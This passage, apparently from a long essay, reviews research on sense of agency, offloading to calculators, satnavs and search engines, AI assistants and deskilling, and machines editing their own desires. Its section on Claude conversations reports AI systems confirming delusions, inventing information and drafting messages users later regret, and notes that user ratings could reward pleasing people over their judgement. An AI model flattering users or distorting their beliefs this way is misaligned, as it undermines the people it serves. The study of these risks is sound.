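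*I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) reports the assisted-pointing experiment mentioned earlier, in which 24 people chose a target on the left or right and moved a mouse pointer to it. The computer helped by pulling the pointer towards the nearest target. A beep followed each hit after 150, 400 or 700 milliseconds, and participants estimated the delay. Lower estimates suggest a stronger sense of agency.

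On average, participants underestimated the delay by 17 milliseconds with no help and by 16 with mild help. They overestimated it by 10 milliseconds with medium help and by 5 with strong help. Coyle and colleagues suggest that a computer may be able to help people up to a tipping point without weakening their sense of control. The change between mild and medium help was statistically significant, but four levels of help are too few to distinguish a tipping point from a steep slope.

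At every level of help, participants chose which target to hit and the computer helped them hit it. Their sense of agency apparently fell as the help increased, even though the result depended on their choice as much as before. By contrast, the students steering a dot felt more in control when the program was discarding some of their commands.

But the time estimates may not be a reliable guide to the feeling of agency. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that the estimates tracked people's sense of agency when two humans worked together but not when a human worked with a computer. *Intentional binding decreases during learning* reports that the shortening of perceived delays weakens as people learn a task, even though ratings of agency tend to rise with performance, as they did in the dot experiment.

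Brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into movement, let experimenters separate what a person intended from what happened. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (Bertoni, Noel and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed trials with a man paralysed in all four limbs. An implant detected his attempts to move his hand, and a sleeve of electrodes then stimulated his muscles to move it. In some trials the sleeve produced the opposite movement, opening his hand when the implant had detected an attempt to close it. He saw a virtual hand instead of his own, and it showed either the movement he had attempted or the opposite one. After each trial he said whether he had generated the movement.

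He consistently answered yes when both hands did the right thing and no when both did the opposite. When only one hand did the right thing, his answers varied. Which hand it was hardly predicted them, but they were related to the phase of a brain rhythm about a quarter of a second before the movement began. In this one man, the feeling of authorship depended partly on the state of his brain before there was any movement.

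People can also feel in control of an interface that isn't responding to them. *Mine Works Better*, a study of brain control in virtual reality, summarises earlier experiments in which researchers faked some or all of the successes. In one, people rated their agency over a robot's movements at 3.1 out of 7 when the interface worked 80% of the time, and at 4.6 when fake successes raised the apparent rate to 90%. In another, flattering feedback changed how well people could actually control the interface. Those who had been bad at using it improved, but those who had been good at it did worse.

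A machine can sometimes preserve a person's sense of agency without faking success. *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions* (Evans, Gale and colleagues, 2015) reports that people generally felt less agency when the feedback didn't match their brain activity, except when the mismatch corrected a poorly controlled action. Electrical stimulation can move a person's muscles for her. *The effect of electrical muscle stimulation on intentional binding* (Nagai, Matsui and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies which found that stimulation at the right moment made people react faster in a pushing task while they kept their sense of agency.

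Someone who wants to know whether she is still steering can therefore try a different choice and see whether the result changes. A student in the dot experiment could have deliberately pressed the wrong key while heading roughly towards the square and found that nothing happened. The test wouldn't work on the God Machine, because anyone who tried it would forget doing so. It would work on the AI that tops up the woman's earnings, though she might need two years. If she earned half as much in the second year and still finished it with exactly $1 million, she would know that her work didn't determine the total.

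## Handing mental work to calculators, maps and search engines

A driver who follows a satnav passes the test of trying a different choice, because typing in another address takes her somewhere else. But she may lose the ability to get there without it. Cognitive offloading is using something outside the head to reduce the mental work a task needs, and people were worrying about it in the fourth century BC. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of the Egyptian god Theuth offering King Thamus the invention of writing as an aid to memory. Thamus replies that writing will weaken memory, because people who can look things up will stop exercising theirs. He adds that they will seem wise while knowing very little, because they will have read a lot without being taught.

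Thamus is making two complaints, one about losing a skill and one about overestimating what one knows. Either could be right without the other. (Plato made both of them in writing.)

### When a tool is part of the thinker

Thamus assumes that what is on the page isn't in the mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers denied this in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to know in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would remember it. They argue that if we would count a process as thinking when it happened inside the head, we should also count it when it happens outside. They conclude that Otto knew the address before he opened the notebook.

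Clark and Chalmers didn't want to count every reference book as part of its reader's mind. Otto's notebook qualifies because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says without checking. He also accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though they were less sure that this condition was necessary. A phone that someone carries only now and then wouldn't qualify. Critics answer that a tool can work closely with a mind without being part of it.

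If Clark and Chalmers are right, someone who secretly altered the notebook would be interfering with Otto's mind and not just his property. But their thesis doesn't establish whether Otto governs himself, because beliefs can be inside a person's head without being the person's own, as when a brainwasher implants them.

The philosopher J. Adam Carter starts from Kant's advice to have the courage to use one's own intelligence. He points out that someone who followed it by never relying on anybody else would know almost nothing. He therefore thinks that an intellectually autonomous person should hand over mental work freely, as long as she can still direct her own thinking.

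To find that point, he borrows a case from Keith Lehrer. Mr Truetemp has a thermometer in his head that gives him accurate beliefs about the temperature, but he doesn't know it is there. He can't take credit for these beliefs because he doesn't know where they come from or why they are reliable. He could if he learned about the thermometer and came to see that it worked. Carter, following Duncan Pritchard, calls this cognitive ownership, and he thinks it matters more than whether the aid is a drug or a device, or whether its user is ill or healthy.

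Michael Lynch imagines a society whose members have the internet wired into their brains and have let their other ways of finding things out decay. Unlike Truetemp, they know about their implants, but they can check an implant only by consulting it, which is like citing a law as proof of its own validity. Carter argues that this is why they lack ownership, and that they could regain it by keeping some independent means of checking.

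This fits awkwardly with the condition that a tool counts as part of the mind only if its owner trusts it without checking. The two can probably be reconciled, since most people trust their eyes but still look twice at a surprising sight. Carter's condition also doesn't require anyone to keep every old skill, since a person who can't do long division can still check one calculator against another.

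### Calculators in school

Schools have tested calculators more thoroughly than most other aids. A 2018 review of mathematics teaching for the EEF, an English education charity, relies mainly on two meta-analyses. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington combined 54 in 2003. Both meta-analyses compared pupils taught with calculators to pupils taught without them. The table shows the difference in calculation skills, in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean that the pupils taught with calculators did better.

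| Meta-analysis | Tested without calculators | Tested with calculators |
|---|---|---|
| Hembree and Dessart | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Ellington | −0.02 | 0.41 |

The right-hand column reflects both what pupils had learned and what the machine did for them, so the middle column is a better test of Thamus's first complaint. It shows no general loss of skill. Problem solving improved slightly in both analyses, by about 0.2.

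Fourth-grade pupils, aged nine or ten, were an exception in Hembree and Dessart's analysis. Those who had learned with a calculator did worse without one than those who had not (−0.15, from seven studies). Results for weaker pupils conflict. Hembree and Dessart found a small loss that could have been due to chance, but Ellington's earlier dissertation, *Effects of hand-held calculators on precollege students in mathematics classes* (2000), found that low-ability pupils' paper-and-pencil skills improved.

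The effect of calculators on attainment seems to depend on pupils' age and how often they use them. The EEF cites a comparison of countries in which, where pupils could use calculators freely, those aged about ten did worse and those aged about fourteen did better. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence by itself. A long-running English study found lower attainment among primary pupils who had access to calculators either rarely or on most days.

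In a project in England, children used calculators throughout primary school. Their teachers also taught them to break numbers down and work in their heads, and expected them to decide for themselves when a calculator was worth using. In a follow-up study, these children understood arithmetic better than a comparison group, were more fluent at it and used calculators less. The comparison schools had used daily quick-fire drills, which presented mental arithmetic as "something to be done quickly or abandoned", and had given pupils little practice in choosing a method.

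Most of the studies in the meta-analyses tested pupils as soon as the teaching ended, and too few checked whether the skills lasted. The studies show that children can learn arithmetic with a calculator available, but not what happens to the skills of an adult who hasn't divided by hand for thirty years.

### Satnavs and spatial memory

The evidence on satellite navigation is about habits built up over years, but is harder to interpret. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 young adults who drove regularly in Montreal. One task used a virtual maze with twelve paths leading out from the centre and landmarks such as trees and pyramids around it. Participants saw the paths two at a time and learned which of each pair led to an object. They could learn where the object lay in relation to the pyramids, or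 just learn to go left when they saw the pyramids. The experimenters then paired the paths differently, so that people who had learned only which way to turn tended to go wrong. Following turn-by-turn directions is more like learning only which way to turn.

Drivers with more lifetime hours of GPS use did slightly worse when they first encountered the new pairs (a correlation of −0.22). They also drew poorer maps of a second maze (−0.22) and noticed fewer landmarks in it (−0.26). Correlations of this size account for only about 5 to 7% of the variation between people. Nine of the 33 correlations between GPS habits and performance were statistically significant. Thirteen of the drivers came back about three years later, and those who had used GPS more in the meantime tended to decline more steeply on one of the maze measures (−0.68) and in map drawing (−0.52).

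Some drivers may have used GPS more because they already had weak spatial memories. Dahmani and Bohbot reject this explanation because heavy users didn't rate their own sense of direction any lower. But drivers with weak spatial memories might not have thought of themselves as bad navigators, since the ratings were a poor guide to ability in this sample. They had no significant relationship with performance in the second maze, and in the first, people who rated themselves highly did worse on one measure.

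A much larger study, *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), found no link. In it, 817 Americans played a phone game in which they studied a map, closed it and steered a boat to a series of goals. People who relied more on GPS didn't take significantly longer routes. But the game tests how well people can follow a map from memory, and GPS might affect only the ability to learn a place by moving around in it, which the mazes test.

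In *GPS use and navigation ability*, Miola, Muffato and colleagues (2024) reviewed 23 studies and pooled the results of 18. GPS use was associated with poorer knowledge of the surroundings (−0.18) and a lower self-rated sense of direction (−0.25), but not with worse wayfinding (0.07, confidence interval −0.28 to 0.41). They judged 69% of the studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

The results for knowledge of the surroundings depend on the type of study. All five studies that asked people about their GPS habits found that heavier users knew less. Among the experiments that gave people a GPS and then tested them, two found that it helped, two that it did harm and two that it made no difference. We would expect roughly this pattern if poor navigators choose to use GPS, although a short experiment couldn't detect damage that takes years. The experiments also have other flaws. In a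 driving simulation described in the 2017 review *Smartphones and Cognition*, one group studied a map for as long as they liked, while the group with voice guidance saw it for only 20 seconds. Any difference in what they learned could be due to the extra time with the map.

Confidence may matter as much as ability. *GPS navigation assistance is associated with driving mobility in older drivers* (2025) reports that healthy older people who depended more on GPS rated their sense of direction lower but did no worse on objective navigation tests. According to *How is GPS used?*, people who depend on GPS also tend to be more anxious about navigating, explore less and believe that navigational ability is fixed. A driver like this might use the satnav because she expects to get lost, and so never find out whether she would have. Her freedom to travel alone could shrink even if her spatial memory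 is fine. But she may also be driving to places she would never have dared to visit without the satnav.

### Search engines and the "Google effect"

Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner introduced the "Google effect" to the scientific literature in *Google Effects on Memory* (2011). In one experiment, people typed trivia statements into a computer. Those who believed the computer would erase the statements remembered more of them than those who believed it would save them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

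Replications have had mixed results. In the original paper's first experiment, people who had just faced hard trivia questions were slower to name the colour of computer-related words, which Sparrow and colleagues took as a sign that they were already thinking of looking up the answers. A large replication project led by Colin Camerer repeated this experiment in 2018 and didn't find the effect. The result about saving and erasing has more support. Schooler and Storm reported in 2021 that people remember saved information less well, provided they have reason to think the computer saves it reliably.

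That condition makes the behaviour look sensible. People who expected the computer not to save the information remembered more, so the experiment shows where people direct their effort, not that their memories have got worse. *Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026), a proposal for designing AI systems that people use through virtual and augmented reality, nevertheless lists the Google effect among the evidence for "longstanding worries about cognitive erosion".

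Thamus's second complaint may fit search engines better. Piumsomboon also cites Fisher and colleagues, who found that internet access inflates people's sense of how much they know. Someone who mistakes what she can look up for what she understands won't see a need to check it, and on Carter's account she then loses ownership of her beliefs without noticing.

### When reliance lowers accuracy

Suppose a shopkeeper adds up 80% of her bills correctly in her head and 95% with a calculator. (All these figures are invented.) After years of relying on the calculator, she gets only 50% right without it. She has gained 15 points whenever she has the calculator and lost 30 whenever she doesn't. If it is missing for a fraction *q* of her bills, relying on it leaves her worse off overall when

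$$30q > 15(1-q), \quad \text{that is, when } q > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Few calculators are missing a third of the time, so on these figures she should use it. She could also practise enough mental arithmetic to stay at 80%, so that using the calculator doesn't make her arithmetic decay.

| Calculator missing | Never uses it | Relies on it | Uses it and practises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80% | 95% | 95% |
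| 5% of the time | 80% | 92.75% | 94.25% |
| One third of the time | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| Half the time | 80% | 72.5% | 87.5% |

Practice always gives the best result, or ties for it, but it takes time. If the calculator is missing for one bill in twenty, practising gains her only 1.5 points, and she might reasonably decide that it isn't worth the time.

The sum gives every bill the same weight, which is a mistake if the calculator tends to fail on the bills that matter most. It also covers only one shopkeeper. If her battery dies, she can borrow a calculator from next door, but in Lynch's story the network fails for everybody at once, so nobody can help.

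A more serious omission is that her accuracy with the calculator may depend on her skill without it. Suppose she means to multiply 38 by 21 but presses an extra zero and gets 7,980. If she is used to estimating, she knows the answer should be near 800 and tries again. The EEF review favours teaching pupils to estimate for this reason. If her first attempt on the calculator is right 90% of the time and she catches half of her mistakes, she reaches 95%. If she loses the habit of estimating and catches none, she drops to 90% even when the calculator is there. Her gain from using it is then 10 points instead of 15, and reliance leaves her worse off once the calculator is missing more than a quarter of the time. She may not realise that her accuracy has fallen, because she no longer notices her mistakes.

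The sum also leaves out the choice of what to calculate. She could total every bill correctly for years and never work out that she loses money on bread. Her accuracy rate would not reveal this, because she never did that calculation.

### Delegating a step or surrendering an aim

A calculator leaves that choice to its user, but a search engine takes over part of it. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, points out that people given a menu rarely ask what isn't on it. Carter's example is a visitor to a new town who looks for something to do, picks one of five suggestions and then lets the search box complete her next question. She makes each choice, but someone else's design has shaped her whole search. The woman choosing between two flats has the same problem if a website picked them. Better reasoning would help her choose between the two but wouldn't show her a flat the website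 left out.

Carter thinks such people can regain ownership by learning how menus steer them. That should help only to a point, since people can know that a list is selective and still have no idea what is missing. They would do better to also look elsewhere, or to write down what they want before they search.

Losing a skill isn't a reliable sign that someone has handed their aims over to a tool. An engineer who can't extract a square root by hand has delegated a step, but she may still decide what to build, and recognise and reject an absurd result. It is more worrying if she can't say what she wanted until the tool has offered her something, or if she can question the result only by asking the same tool again. Piumsomboon asks designers to let people endorse, contest and override the help they receive. But a right to override does little for someone who can no longer tell when to use it,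 and AI assistants make that judgement harder because they can suggest the question as well as the answer.

How her use varies is another clue. The children in the English calculator project put the calculator aside when they could manage without it, and a driver who turns off the satnav on roads she knows is doing the same. She should be more concerned if she set out wanting to drive along the sea but took the motorway because the satnav showed it was twelve minutes quicker, although she was in no hurry.

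## Handing judgement to AI assistants

A woman deciding whether to leave her job can use a calculator to work out how long her savings would last. An AI assistant can do the same calculation, but it can also tell her that creative work should matter more to her than pay, that her manager is treating her badly and that she should resign, and then write her resignation letter. Because it can supply the goal, the reasons and the decision, she may never have to form a judgement of her own.

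In *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) argue that the good record of writing and calculators gives little reassurance about AI assistants. They say that nobody designed a calculator to maximise the time people spend using it, whereas companies often design AI products to hold their users' attention. An assistant that remembers its user may also get better at predicting her while she gets less practice at deciding. They concede that this doesn't apply to systems that retain nothing about their users. The paper offers a theory, so the evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

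### Working without the assistant

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through fifteen fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first twelve. GPT-5 already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three alone. The control group did all fifteen alone. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay didn't depend on correct answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of giving up.

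Liu and colleagues excluded people from this experiment if they failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. This was a flaw, because the rules removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the AI group, where people who couldn't do fractions could still submit correct answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the help began. It also gave the control group a sidebar of worked examples, which was removed at the same point as the AI. The third used a similar design for reading comprehension, with five practice questions and three test questions.

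The table shows how people did on the final three problems, with effect sizes in standard deviations.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved (AI group / control) | Effect | Skipped (AI group / control) | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | −0.45 | 20% / 11% | 0.27 |
| Fractions with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | −0.20 | 10% / 7% | 0.10 |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | −0.42 | 8% / 1% | 0.42 |

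All the differences were statistically significant except the one for skipping in the second experiment. The second experiment was the largest and had the fairer comparison for fractions, so its 6-point gap is a better guide than the first experiment's 17-point gap.

How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, 27% had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% hadn't used it. On the final problems, the answer-seekers solved 65% and skipped 13%, while the hint-users solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. But people chose how to use the AI, so the choice may reflect existing differences between them. Those who didn't use the AI solved 89%, well above the control group's 77%, although both groups had worked unaided. They were probably more able or more motivated to begin with, even though the groups'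 pretest scores didn't differ significantly.

Ten minutes of help can't have made anyone forget fractions. Part of the gap probably reflects missed practice, since the control group had just practised and one of the three test problems repeated one from the practice set. The skipping is more worrying. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers make unaided work feel slower and harder by comparison, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. They tested people immediately, so they can't say whether the effect lasts until the next day or builds up over years.

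### Evidence from schools and clinics

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports a field experiment on AI help in ordinary lessons, with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The experiment covered four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others had GPT Tutor, which used input from teachers and gave hints rather than answers, according to the business school magazine Knowledge at Wharton. A control group had only textbooks and notes.

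During practice, students with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group, and those with GPT Tutor did 127% better. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base did 17% worse than the control group. GPT Tutor largely avoided this harm, but its advantage in practice didn't carry over to unaided work. Because this was a randomised trial in real classes, it is good evidence that unrestricted AI help can reduce learning. It can't show that people lose skills they already have, since these students were still acquiring them.

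Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the team compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the system's introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these procedures before the introduction and 22.4% after it. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

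The drop matters to patients, but the study didn't assign anyone to use AI, and the mix of patients or the season may have changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also warned against concluding that AI alone caused the drop.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before using AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For inexperienced endoscopists, the figures were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed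 significantly from its starting rate.

For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after using AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 lies outside that range, although its own interval reached 0.89. But the two studies measured different things, and three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The Polish doctors were also working without AI while it was in routine use around them, so they may have been missing a prompt they had come to expect. The studies leave it uncertain whether AI makes experienced endoscopists worse.

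Surveys can cover more of ordinary life but are worse at identifying causes. Michael Gerlich's *AI Tools in Society* (2025) found that heavier users of AI tools tended to score lower on measures of critical thinking. Liu and colleagues classify this evidence as correlational. People who dislike thinking things through may use AI more, just as poor navigators may use GPS more, and Gerlich's survey can't rule that out.

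### What people let an assistant decide

A person can keep all her skills and still act against her values by sending a message that an assistant wrote. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about her situation, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts in ways that don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, or pressure her into ranking economic needs above wildlife when she otherwise wouldn't. It might also draft a public comment for her that misstates her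 position.

Transcripts rarely reveal what people value, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured whether a conversation had the *potential* to disempower someone. These are the rates of severe cases, as Anthropic summarises them:

| What the conversation could distort | What counts as severe | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms delusions or invents information | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 |
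| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Rates also varied by topic, with moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

Some users showed signs of actual harm. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief or acted on one, for example by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, the user had acted in a way that didn't fit their values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it because the words didn't feel like their own.

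Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements, but their method could detect one only if the user recognised the problem in the same conversation. Someone whose values had really shifted would have no reason to complain. The ratings were also approximate. A version of Claude assigned them, and its ratings were within one level of the human rating more than 95% of the time, but that is a loose match on a scale with only four levels.

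Assistants rarely had to push users, who asked what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, and usually accepted the reply. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Ratings fell below average when users regretted what they had done, but stayed above average when they had adopted false beliefs. An assistant trained on such ratings could therefore learn to please people at the expense of their judgement.

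Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users and found that they used chatbots where they felt that doing so gave them more agency. The users whom Claude had misled seemed satisfied too, so this feeling is a poor guide to whether people actually gain agency.

### Amplification or delegation

Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, propose measures to distinguish help that adds to a person's thinking from help that replaces it. They start with three scores on the same kind of task, which are the person's score alone (*Q*<sub>H</sub>), the AI's score alone (*Q*<sub>A</sub>) and their score together (*Q*<sub>HA</sub>). The gain from working together is

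$$\text{gain} = \frac{Q_{HA} - \max(Q_H, Q_A)}{\max(Q_H, Q_A)}$$

In one example, an engineer looking for the cause of a fault is right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time alone, and together they are right 92% of the time. The gain over the AI alone is (0.92 − 0.80) / 0.80, or 15%, so each contributes something the other lacks.

That score doesn't measure changes in the engineer's own ability. Di Santi and Florida therefore add a drift rate, the change in her unaided score over time. Suppose she takes another test without the AI a year later and gets 62%. Her drift is −8 points a year, even if she and the AI still score 92% together. They count help as amplification only if there is a gain from working together and her unaided score doesn't fall.

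They also measure dependence by dividing the AI's score by the joint score. Here that gives 0.80 / 0.92, or 0.87, which they class as AI-dominated. This ratio can mislead, because an engineer who scored 90% alone and ignored the AI would get 0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89, and would look more dependent.

Di Santi and Florida tried out the measures on simulated workers. None of 2,640 combinations of settings produced a gain, because the simulation treated an assisted answer as the AI's answer. When they added a term that let human skill improve the assisted answer, 556 of 1,215 runs did. These results follow from the assumptions and aren't evidence about real people, but they illustrate that someone who accepts every answer can't do better than the AI.

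The measures suit fault-finding because there is a right answer to score against. There is no such answer for the woman deciding whether to resign, and a result that is good by the assistant's standards may not be good by hers.

### Good advice and withered judgement

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has proposed "Choice Engines", AI systems that recommend options suited to each user and correct for the user's biases. Users remain free to reject the recommendations. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues that such a system could make its users less self-governing even if its advice were excellent.

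Sunstein's case starts from John Stuart Mill's claim that people should choose for themselves because they know their own circumstances best. That reason weakens if an AI knows more than they do about their habits and likely regrets. But Mill's other reason was that people develop judgement by choosing. He thought that mental and moral powers, like muscles, are "improved only by being used".

A woman who lets an AI assistant pick her car may get a better one than she would have chosen, and handing over one purchase does her little harm. If she does the same with her investments, medical treatment and career for ten years, she gets little practice at weighing trade-offs. The gap between the assistant's judgement and hers grows, which makes deferring to it look even more sensible. She can still refuse its advice, but she has become worse at telling when she should. She is also an easier target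 if whoever owns the assistant later decides to exploit her.

The evidence for this decline is indirect. *Brave New Nudge* cites the Turkish trial, but that trial tested mathematics, and nobody has studied how a decade of AI advice affects people's judgement about what matters to them. The argument also depends on her letting the engine weigh the options as well as research them. If the engine estimates repair costs and she decides how much reliability matters compared with price, she is still exercising the judgement Mill cared about.

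The essay also raises a problem that would arise even if her judgement stayed sharp. The engine is supposed to steer her towards what she would choose if she were well informed and free of bias, so something has to determine what counts as a bias. A snack at ten at night could be a failure of self-control or a pleasure she is right to value. If the engine settles this and she never considers it, she isn't living that part of her life by her own values.

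### Experts and good tutors

People have long relied on doctors, lawyers and accountants, and few would say that a patient who takes her doctor's advice has stopped governing herself. Sharma and colleagues agree that deference isn't disempowering in itself. A doctor has great influence over what a patient believes and which treatments she can get, but whether this disempowers her depends on whether the doctor serves what she considers her best interests. They also don't count losing a skill, such as navigating by the stars, as a loss of power in itself.

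This reply defeats any general objection to taking advice, but it is less reassuring when someone consults an assistant on everything. A solicitor advises on the lease, not on whether her client should marry. She also has professional duties, and her client can ask another solicitor who doesn't share her blind spots. Appointments cost money, so people settle most things themselves. An assistant that is always available and seldom declines to answer removes that limit on how often they seek advice.

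Human teachers also hold back help when a student needs practice, and AI can do the same. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, randomly assigned 274 people to study mathematics with hints from ChatGPT, from human tutors or not at all. Only the ChatGPT group learned significantly more than the group without hints, though the two hint groups didn't differ significantly from each other. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a 2026 study of disadvantaged students, reports that AI mentoring can help students manage their own learning if it focuses on strategy and never supplies the answer.

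It is less clear how long such gains last. The mentoring study calls for longer follow-up. In colonoscopy, the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring signal, but the Norwegian beginners kept no significant benefit once they stopped using AI. The evidence that good design can prevent harm is stronger than the evidence that it leaves people with lasting new skills.

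### Checks a user can run

Someone who wants to know whether she is losing a skill can do some of the work without AI at regular intervals, as Di Santi and Florida suggest. She needs a score from before she started relying on AI, and enough tasks of similar difficulty each time. A person who gets 70% right on average will often score anywhere from 12 to 16 out of 20 by chance, so one low score is only weak evidence of decline. Recording how soon she gives up is also useful, since the people in Liu and colleagues' experiments also became more likely to skip tasks.

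She doesn't need to test every skill. Margondai and colleagues accept that people relearn things faster than they first learned them, but point out that a doctor or pilot may need a skill before there is time to relearn it. Unaided practice makes most sense for skills like these, and for those she uses to notice the assistant's mistakes.

Someone who consults an assistant about a personal decision can write down her verdict and her reasons before asking. If the assistant changes her mind, she can then check whether it gave her a new fact, exposed a mistake or only sounded confident. If she can't write anything, she learns that she was about to ask the assistant to choose her goal as well as the means.

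She can also describe a quarrel again from the other person's side, in a new conversation. An assistant that agrees with whoever is asking will probably switch sides, which would show that its first verdict was worth very little. Finally, she can leave a drafted message overnight and rewrite it in her own words before sending it, because the users who regretted their messages did so only after sending them.

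## Whether the change alters what the person wants

Someone who writes down her own verdict before asking an assistant can later compare it with the assistant's, because she still judges by roughly the same standards. An edit to her mind that removes a craving or adds a liking changes those standards too. She may then be delighted with a result she would once have tried to avoid, and it is hard to say whether her earlier or later opinion should count.

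### Editing a desire directly

Suber points out that people who want to stop drinking can follow programmes with some record of success, such as Alcoholics Anonymous, and that the hard part is finding the will to do so day after day. For a machine that could rewrite its own code, working out which lines produced the craving might be very difficult, but changing them would then be routine and need no willpower. If a being is freer the more easily it can bring its first-order desires into line with its second-order ones, this machine would be much freer than a human alcoholic.

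But the machine will make the edit only if its wish to quit is stronger than its wish to drink. Suber calls a drinker whose wish to quit is stronger "reform-minded", and self-editing would free her. A "reform-averse" drinker wants a drink more than she wants to stop wanting one, so she wouldn't install the edit even if she only had to press a button. If her weak wish to quit made her feel guilty, she might use the same technique to delete that wish, which would entrench her addiction. Suber thinks this would make her less free, because she would have less to deliberate about.

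The strength of a desire also varies from day to day. A drinker who wants to quit normally has to resist her craving every day, but if she could edit her desires, she would have to act on that wish only once. The same is true of a wish to be rid of her guilt about drinking. Suppose she would remove her craving on 5% of days and her guilt on 1%. The chance that she removes the craving first is 5 in 6, or 83%. If she had to request the same edit on two randomly chosen days before getting it, the odds would rise from 5:1 to 25:1, and the chance to 96%. This kind of waiting rule favours whichever wish she has more often, which is not always the better one.

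### Consent one step at a time

An edit can also change desires that its owner never meant to touch. In Suber's account, a machine revises its code to satisfy desire A, and the revision happens to leave it with desire B. Revising itself to satisfy B then leaves it with C. He calls this "desire surfing" and sees no reason for the series to stop, or to avoid desires that the machine would once have found abhorrent. One machine might look for joy and come to prefer tranquillity, which he counts as learning. Another might try to become more considerate and end up willing to use violence to get its way. A third might try to cure its migraines, make a mistake, and become unable to stop causing them, although they hurt as much as before.

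Suber would let others intervene when the new desires threaten other people. Otherwise, he thinks there is much less reason to condemn the outcome if the machine consented to each step beforehand. Somebody who made you vile, and made you like it, would have done you a terrible wrong even though you approved afterwards, but the surfing machine changed itself willingly. Many decent adults are also happy to have become people they would have deplored when they were young.

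It is less clear what the machine consented to. It agreed to a revision that it hoped would satisfy A, and to pursue B once it wanted B, but it never agreed to start wanting B. In a footnote, Suber allows that we could treat consent as mistaken or coerced if it rests on a desire that came only from amateur self-surgery. That describes nearly every step of desire surfing after the first, so the exception could invalidate most of the machine's consent. Consent might still cover a new desire if the machine knew that it was a likely side effect, much as a patient consents to the known risks of an operation.

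### Gandhi and the pills

Even small, foreseeable changes can add up to an appalling one. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), Gandhi turns down $1 million to take a pill that would make him an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want anyone to die. He then accepts $1 million to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, since he would still be very unlikely to kill anybody and the money could save lives. After each pill, he gets the same offer again.

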